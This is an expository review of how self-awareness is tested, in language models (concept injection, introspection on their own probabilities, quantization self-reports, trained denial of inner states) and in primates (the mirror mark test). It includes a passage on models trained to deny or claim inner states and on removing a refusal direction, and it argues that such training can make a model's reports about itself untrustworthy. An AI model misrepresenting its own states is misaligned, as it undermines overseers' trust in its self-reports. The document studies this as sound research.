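The grammar experiment used 294 pairs of sentences on which the models did not all agree. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation between those answers and the probabilities of a copy that had different starting weights. Difficulty understanding the questions does not fully explain these results, because the models usually chose the grammatical sentence when asked.

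After controlling for similarity, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The correlation was about 0.05 lower than for pairs of models from different families. They found the same pattern in word prediction, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, news articles, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. The conclusion was the same when they analyzed only the largest models.

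The comparison with near-identical copies is a strength of the study, but only the OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had such copies. The questions were also about English, not about the model, so a model could answer them from what it had learned about grammar without needing to use its own probabilities. The results are therefore good evidence that a model's answers about language do not reveal its probabilities, but weaker evidence that it could not report on itself if asked to.

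A better test of the two positions would repeat Binder and colleagues' experiment with a near-identical copy as the second model. It would need many prompts, because if the two models gave the same response to 90% of them, only 100 out of every 1,000 could show whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts its copy.

The second model can be very simple. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model then had to learn which group new sentences belonged to. A classifier that used only the input words, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have succeeded by learning something about the sentences, such as whether they described an unethical act. When Singh and colleagues used groups unrelated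 to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common group.

### Planting a fact inside the model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection, which he first published in 2025. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and could change their activations directly. The procedure has four steps:

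1. Record the model's activations as it prepares to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. The remainder represents the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and will do so on some trials.
3. On injection trials, add the remainder to the model's activations at one layer while it reads the question and responds.
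4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released versions of the Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the trials are independent, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 4%.

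This design controls for training text because the model cannot have read which concept the researcher would inject. The question is also the same with and without an injection, so it doesn't reveal the answer. To check whether injections simply made Opus 4.1 say yes more often, Lindsey injected concepts during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The number of yes answers did not increase.

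A model might still report that something is unusual without detecting an injection in particular. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. This is only weak evidence that they confused the prompt with an injection, because they had no way to report that the prompt was responsible.

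The researchers then gave the models this option. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used. In one of Lindsey's own experiments, Claude models could report a concept that was injected while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly. The models could evidently keep the injected concept separate from the text, at least in some circumstances.

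### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected without knowing which one. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4% to 54% of trials and Llama on 4% to 32%. Qwen named the right concept on at most 14% of trials and Llama on at most 13%. These rates leave out incoherent responses, which Lindsey counted as failures, so they are higher than they would be under Lindsey's scoring.

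The wrong guesses had little connection to the injected concepts. Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of these guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. A model with partial access to an injected thought about the ocean, for example, should sometimes guess a related word such as "sea".

Correct guesses could come from the injection itself, because adding the representation of bread to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread". In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to respond. The model then identified the concept much less often, but its ability to detect an injection did not drop in the same way.

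In another experiment, the researchers set each model's previous response to the concept word, so the word was visible in the conversation. This helped the models identify the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Neither model reported an injected thought when the word was visible but nothing was injected. This is some evidence against the idea that the models react to anything unusual, although a single stray word may be much less disruptive than an instruction to be obsessed.

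Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 ordinary control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, but with so few trials, the true rates could be as high as about 12% and 7%. More importantly, injections made Qwen answer yes to some very strange questions. At one layer and strength, it answered yes on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

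At many layers, Qwen was also as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The detection rates at those layers are therefore not evidence of introspection. But at the best layers, Qwen said yes more often to the question about itself than to any control question. A tester should report this difference, not just the detection rate.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the network of Gemma 3 27B. Detecting an injection depended on layers about 70% of the way through the network, while naming the concept depended mostly on separate processes in later layers. They also found that no single direction in the activations explained detection, so the model wasn't detecting injections simply because some concepts made it more likely to say yes.

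Testers should therefore score detection and identification separately. Two concept-injection tests might agree because both measure whether a model detects something unusual, and that agreement would not be evidence that the model knows what it is processing.

### Asking about a fact that lasts

Injected concepts are temporary and unnatural. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether models could report a more lasting fact about themselves. It compared ordinary 16-bit copies of four models with copies quantized to 8 and 4 bits, meaning that their weights, the numbers learned in training, were stored at lower precision.

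A model may answer that it is quantized because its training text mentioned that companies often quantize language models. But all three copies had the same training text and learned the same ways of describing themselves, so such an answer would not vary with precision, and only a difference between the copies' answers could be evidence of introspection.

Izawa and colleagues asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights used. They used 240 versions of the questions, with the answer options in different orders. The 8-bit copies answered much like the 16-bit ones. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3 8B reported quantization more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to poorer performance rather than self-knowledge. Showing the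 models their own earlier responses did not consistently help.

The copies failed to report their precision even though their activations contained that information. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell the three precisions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier given only the copies' written text was right slightly less than 40% of the time.

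The models may have failed at first because they had nothing to compare their activations with. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, but a quantized model has no example of what its activations would be like at another precision. When Izawa and colleagues trained the models to report their precision, the models soon succeeded. But they failed with quantization methods that the training had not included, and even with a familiar method when the researchers changed one of its settings. As with an animal trained to touch marks, this success is better evidence of a learned association than of self-knowledge.

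Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) also found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a model can contain information it cannot report. They gave OLMo 3 32B a list of nine sentences, changed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Early in the model's initial training, a classifier could identify the sentence from the activations with 98.3% accuracy, but the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of that training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

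Even a network with random, untrained weights carried some of this information. A classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that a model could learn to report the location of a change without any broader ability to examine its own processing. They did not show that the model used the same information as the classifier.

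### Trained denial as a problem of motivation

A language model with access to information about its own states may fail a test because its developer trained it to deny having inner states, just as a chimpanzee that recognises itself can fail the mark test because it doesn't care about the mark. A model trained to claim inner states could pass without having access to them.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how often 115 models denied or hedged about having experiences. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), in each of the 4,595 conversations DeTure asked a model about its preferences, let it choose a creative prompt, and then surveyed it about its experience. DeTure argues that if developers train a model to misrepresent its own states, nobody should trust its other reports about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* argues more narrowly that trained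 statements about experience are not evidence about the experience they describe.

Some denials of sentience may be sincere, meaning that they match what the model internally represents as true. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect what a model believes found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. But training can change what a model represents as true as well as what it says, so a denial that matches the model's beliefs may still involve no introspection.

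The effect on test scores is easier to establish. Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B. At a moderate injection strength, the model's detection rate then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained models to say they have thoughts and internal states, and detection rates also rose substantially.

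The model may have become more willing to report injections without becoming better at detecting them. The skill measure *d*′, used earlier for confidence tests, can help to check this. To calculate it, convert the detection and false-alarm rates to positions on the normal curve and subtract. After the researchers removed the refusal pattern, it was:

0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.80

A more reluctant model with the same *d*′, which reported only 10.8% of injections, would give a false alarm on about 0.12% of trials without an injection, so testers could easily observe none. A change in willingness to report could therefore explain the higher detection rate on its own, if the evidence is normally distributed and varies equally on both kinds of trial.

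Comparing versions of a model can help to separate willingness from ability. Several of these studies did so:

| Study | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Base, released and refusal-avoiding Claude models | No base model detected injections better than chance, and refusal-avoiding versions of some older models did better than the released ones |
| Macar and colleagues | Base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B, and four training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B | Neither base model could tell injections from controls, and OLMo began to do so after training on preferred and rejected responses |
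| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B at successive points in training, ending with a base model | The final base model could locate an injection |
| Song and colleagues | Base and chat versions of several Llama and Qwen models | There was no sign of privileged access |
| Binder and colleagues | Models before and after training to predict themselves | GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% |

In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the base version of Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Training on example conversations did not solve this problem in OLMo, but later training on pairs of better and worse responses did. Less willingness to say yes cannot explain this change alone, because a model that had only become less willing would still report injections equally often on trials with and without them.

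However, a base model's failure to answer yes or no correctly does not prove that it lacks information about the injection. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the base model only had to choose where a change had been made, not whether there had been one, so a tendency to say yes or no could not affect its score. Accuracy still depended on the layer, falling from 89.6% when the researchers made the change at layer 0 to 37.7% when they made it at layer 6.

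The prompt can also change how readily a model claims inner states. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tested whether telling models to focus continuously on their own processing led them to report subjective experience, and compared this instruction with three matched controls. Such controls can show that the instruction affects what models claim, but not that the claims are true, because an instruction to focus on oneself may lead a model to imitate human writing about experience.

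Testers could instead measure willingness with a question whose answer is visible in the text, much as researchers mark an animal's wrist. For example, they could insert an out-of-place word into the model's previous response and ask whether it notices anything unusual about what it wrote. A model that denies noticing the word but can point it out when asked to proofread the same text is probably reluctant to make the kind of report the test requires. Its failure to report an injected concept would be weak evidence that it cannot detect one.

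## Deciding what a correlation with a rival trait means

The proportion of children who recognise themselves at a given stage of development varies with their intelligence, as Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) note in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*. Once a tester has ruled out chance, age and shared method, a correlation like this could still have three causes:

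- contamination: ability raises scores on the self-awareness test directly, however self-aware the subject is
- requirement: self-awareness depends on ability, so abler subjects tend to be more self-aware
- benefit: self-awareness improves performance on the ability tasks, for instance because a child who notices its own mistakes can correct them

### Three causes, one set of correlations

A tester might have a mark test, an obstacle test and an ability score free of measurement error. The links in this table are the strengths of the causal effects, on the same scale as correlations. The expected correlation between two scores is the product of the links along the path that connects them, or the sum of those products if there is more than one path.

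| Cause | Links | Correlation between the two tests | Correlation of each test with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Ability (0.48) and self-awareness (0.36) each affect both tests, and are unrelated to each other | 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Requirement | Ability affects self-awareness (0.80), which affects both tests (0.60) | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| Benefit | Self-awareness affects ability (0.80) and both tests (0.60) | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 |

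The correlations are identical, so the tester cannot choose between the causes from the matrix alone, even with thousands of subjects. Holding ability constant also leaves the same partial correlation in all three cases:

(0.36 − 0.48 × 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48²) = 0.13 ÷ 0.77 = 0.17

If ability contaminates the tests, this calculation is right, because what remains is due to self-awareness. But if self-awareness requires ability, the calculation removes 64% of the variation in self-awareness (0.80²), and the tests look worse than they are. In the extreme case, where all the differences in self-awareness come from ability, each test would correlate 0.60 with ability and nothing would remain (0.36 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0). The tester would conclude that the tests measured only ability, even though self-awareness had produced all of their agreement.

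### What three accounts of mirror self-recognition predict

Gallup proposed in 1982 that self-awareness is what makes it possible to attribute mental states to others. On this view, self-awareness benefits mainly social skills. Anderson and Gallup add empathy, consolation and reconciliation, and cite evidence that recognising one's own face and thinking about other minds involve overlapping brain areas. This overlap is only modest support for the view, because it could also occur if both abilities depended on a third. According to the magazine Nautilus, Gallup's early comparison of chimpanzees and monkeys pointed to a difference in intellectual capacity, not learning ability. His account therefore gives little reason to expect a strong correlation between self-awareness and speed of learning.

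In *Mental evolution and development* (2001), Suddendorf and Whiten instead proposed that self-recognition and several other abilities share a requirement. They drew on the idea that children begin to form secondary representations (models that differ from what they currently perceive) in their second year, and that these let them recognise themselves in mirrors, pretend, show empathy, reason about means and ends, and find objects moved out of sight. In an earlier commentary, *Simpler for Evolution*, Suddendorf credited great apes with this ability at about the level of a two-year-old, but found no convincing evidence that they can represent something as a representation. On this view, an ape could recognise itself without fully understanding other minds.

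Heyes doubted that chimpanzees touch the marks because of what they see in the mirror. In one study she cites, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one, but the standard deviation with the mirror was 8.0. In another, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror. If recovery from the anaesthetic explains the touches, passing should correlate with how often an animal normally touches its face, and not with ability. Heyes also argued that even if chimpanzees do use the mirror, they need no self-concept to do so. Passing might then depend on learning how mirrors work, which would be a form of contamination.

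None of these researchers predicted particular correlations, but their accounts imply roughly these patterns:

| Account | Simple learning | Hidden objects and pretence | Understanding others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness is the basis of understanding others (Gallup) | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Both need secondary representation (Suddendorf and Whiten) | Weak | Strong | Strong where the task needs secondary representation |
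| Touches do not depend on the mirror (Heyes) | None | None | None |
| Animals learn to use mirrors without a self-concept (Heyes) | Strong | Weak | Weak |

A broad ability score averages all three kinds of task, so every account except chance touching predicts some correlation with it. Separate scores for each kind of task are more informative. The social advantage described earlier, which Krachun and colleagues found in 2019 among chimpanzees that passed, fits Gallup's account best.

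In a task from Völter and Call's (2018) *Intuitive optics*, a chimpanzee sees two open boxes of food before the experimenter puts a mirror in the box with less, so that its contents appear doubled. Three of six chimpanzees still chose the box that held more. The task involves a mirror and a conflict between appearance and knowledge, but it does not require the animal to recognise itself. If the mark test correlated more strongly with this task than with simply using a mirror to find food, secondary representation would be a more likely explanation than skill with mirrors.

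### The objection that validity depends on causes

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They therefore reject the idea that correlations with other traits determine validity. By their definition, the mark test would be valid in the requirement and benefit examples, despite its correlation of 0.48 with ability. They argue that researchers should study how an attribute affects the scores. For the mark test, that means showing that the animal sees the mark in the mirror, connects the image with its own face and uses what it sees to guide its hand.

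In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the same three researchers argue that a model of differences between people does not by itself explain what happens within one person. For example, differences in ability might explain why some chimpanzees pass and others fail, even if every chimpanzee that passes does so by recognising itself.

The objection is right about what validity is, but researchers still need correlations. They cannot observe self-awareness directly or vary it at will, so they have to test causal claims about it through their consequences. If self-awareness causes differences in both mark-test and obstacle-test scores in the same population, the scores should correlate, unless some other cause cancels the effect. When large samples and reliable tests show no correlation, at least one of the causal claims is probably wrong. Correlations are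 therefore useful for rejecting causal explanations, but not for choosing between explanations that predict the same correlations.

The definition also doesn't specify how much the trait must affect scores. Even the contaminated test satisfies it, because self-awareness has some effect on the scores. In that example, self-awareness accounts for 13% of the variation in each test (0.36²) and ability for 23% (0.48²), so a tester who wanted to compare individuals' self-awareness would still need a better test.

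### Subjects who pass one test and fail the other

Individual results can show differences that a correlation hides. In a hypothetical colony of 100 chimpanzees, 40 pass both a mark test and a hidden-object task, 28 fail both, 30 pass only the hidden-object task and two pass only the mark test. In a second colony of 100, 40 again pass both and 28 fail both, but 30 pass only the mark test and two pass only the hidden-object task. The correlation is 0.47 in both colonies. In the first, almost every animal that passes the mark test also passes the hidden-object task, as one would expect if self-recognition required the ability that the task measures. In the second, almost every animal that passes the hidden-object task also passes the mark test, as one would expect if that ability depended on self-recognition.

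The first colony's results would look the same if both tests measured only ability and the mark test was harder. To check this, the tester should retest the exceptions. If the two chimpanzees that passed only the mark test keep doing so, self-recognition probably does not require the ability the other task measures. If other chimpanzees also keep passing only the hidden-object task, a single trait cannot explain both tests. Those animals could still be failing the mark test because marks don't interest them, so the tester should also see how they respond to a mark they can see directly.

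Exceptions are useful only if both results are trustworthy. Rajala and colleagues' rhesus monkeys failed the mark test, but used a mirror to groom around implants on their heads and to look at their genitals. The researchers concluded that the monkeys recognised themselves and that the mark test had failed to detect this. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* objects that the monkeys could probably feel the implants, and that the researchers did not report how often the monkeys touched them while looking away from the mirror. It proposes removing the implants, letting the wounds heal and repeating the mark test.

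### Changing one trait at a time

An intervention can separate causes that produce the same correlations. The tester can change the test as well as the subject:

| Intervention | Contamination | Requirement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the self-awareness test less demanding of ability | Its correlation with ability falls | The correlation stays about the same | The correlation stays about the same |
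| Improve ability | Self-awareness scores rise | Self-awareness scores rise | Self-awareness scores do not change |
| Improve self-awareness | Ability scores do not change | Ability scores do not change | Ability scores rise |

The easiest change is usually to make the test less demanding, for example by replacing a spoken question with silent pointing. Improving self-awareness alone is the hardest, because researchers have no established way to do it. With language models, testers can at least change one internal state at a time, as in concept injection.

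Anderson and Gallup describe experiments that temporarily impaired people's self-recognition by using a drug to deactivate one side of the brain. People then looked at an image that blended their own face equally with a famous one. They reported seeing the famous face when the right side was inactive and their own face when the left side was. Comparing the two sides controls for the general effects of sedating half the brain, but not for other abilities that depend more on the right side. Testing recognition of a friend's face in the same way would help show whether the effect is specific to the self.

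### Macaques trained to pass the mark test

The most ambitious interventions in animals are the macaque experiments mentioned earlier, from Neng Gong's laboratory in China. In the first, reported in *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015), Chang, Fang and colleagues seated monkeys in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces, and gave them food for touching the spot. After two to five weeks, the monkeys touched harmless light spots and odourless dye that they saw in the mirror.

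Back in their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched the mark and then looked at or smelled their fingers, and used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. None of the four untrained monkeys that had experience with mirrors did so. An exact test gives *p* = 0.06. Gong told Live Science, in *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, that monkeys have the brain "hardware" for self-recognition but need "software" from training.

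Anderson and Gallup called the result a trained simulation of self-recognition. They compared it to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the score but not the intelligence. The monkeys had completed thousands of trials and touched laser spots on the wall as readily as spots on parts of their bodies they could see directly. Anderson and Gallup also considered the monkeys' self-exploration simpler and more stereotyped than that of chimpanzees, and suspected that the monkeys could see or feel the fresh dye without a mirror.

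Gong's team then designed training that did not involve the face. In the Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017), three monkeys learned to touch a laser spot on a nearby board that they could see only in the mirror. When the researchers moved the spot to the monkeys' faces, all three monkeys touched it. Unlike untrained monkeys, they also passed the mark test with dye and explored their bodies in the mirror.

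*Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, describes a further control. A trained monkey and an untrained one shared a cage, separated by either glass or a mirror. Both behaved socially when they saw each other through the glass, but only the trained monkey responded to the mirror by touching itself. The trained monkey had evidently not just learned to touch itself whenever it saw a monkey.

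The new training answers well the objection that the researchers had rewarded the monkeys for touching their faces. But a monkey that has learned to reach for the real location of any spot it sees in a mirror could apply the same rule when the spot is on its face. The monkeys' unprompted exploration is harder to explain this way. Even so, the primate researcher Annika Paukner told Popular Science, in *The test used to see if animals are self-aware*, that she was not sure the monkeys' sense of themselves had changed, rather than their understanding of mirrors.

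Food rewards may not be necessary for this kind of learning. In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021), researchers touched a Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a mirror. After two weeks, she touched laser spots on her body that she could see only in the mirror, although they had never rewarded her for touching herself. Simple conditioning is therefore a less likely explanation, but the result comes from one animal.

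The training could have created self-awareness, taught only the behaviour, or given monkeys that were already self-aware the skill to show it. Gong's team favours the last explanation. A body-as-obstacle test before and after the training could help distinguish these explanations. Monkeys that were already self-aware should pass both times. If the training created self-awareness, they should fail before and pass after, and an untrained group should not improve. If the training taught only the behaviour, they should fail both times. The obstacle test would have to be one that monkeys could not solve by feeling resistance alone.

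Anderson and Gallup also suggested taking the mirror away for a while as a follow-up test, because macaques that have grown used to their reflections often treat them as strangers again when the mirror returns. By contrast, two-thirds of 12 chimpanzees reacted to a mirror as they had eight years earlier. The two researchers also proposed testing whether trained monkeys can guide a hand to hidden food by watching the hand's reflection. This was a reasonable test of the monkeys from 2015, but not of those from 2017, which had been trained on almost the same task.

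### Decision rules

These rules assume that the tester has corrected for unreliability and age, and that the confidence intervals are narrow enough to distinguish the patterns. "Ability" can stand for any rival trait.

| Pattern | Decision |
|---|---|
| The self-awareness tests agree, and neither correlates with ability | Keep both. Ability does not explain the agreement, but check other rival traits. |
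| They agree and correlate with ability, and still agree with ability held constant | Keep both and report the correlation with and without the control. The control may have removed some self-awareness. |
| They agree, but not with ability held constant | Do not claim that they measure more than ability, but do not discard them yet. Make them less demanding of ability and repeat the study. If their correlation with ability falls, ability was contaminating them. |
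| They do not agree, but both correlate with ability | Do not use either as a measure of self-awareness without new evidence. |
| They correlate with neither each other nor ability | Check the pass rates and methods. If these are sound, report two separate scores instead of one self-awareness score. |
| Some subjects repeatedly pass only the self-awareness test, and others only the ability test | Reject the explanation that both measure one trait. Check motivation and method before crediting self-awareness. |
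| Training in the rival trait raises scores on a self-awareness test | Give a different self-awareness test that does not use the trained skill. If those scores rise too, self-awareness may have changed. If not, treat the gain as specific to the first test. |
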